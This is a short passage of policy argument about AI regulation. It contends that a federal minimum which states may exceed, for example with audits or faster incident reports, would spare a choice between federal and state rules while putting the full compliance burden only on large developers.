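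A federal minimum that states may exceed would mostly remove the need to choose between federal and state rules. Every American developer would have to meet the minimum, and a state could also require audits or faster incident reports. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, but the full duties fall only on large companies, for which the extra paperwork is a small expense.
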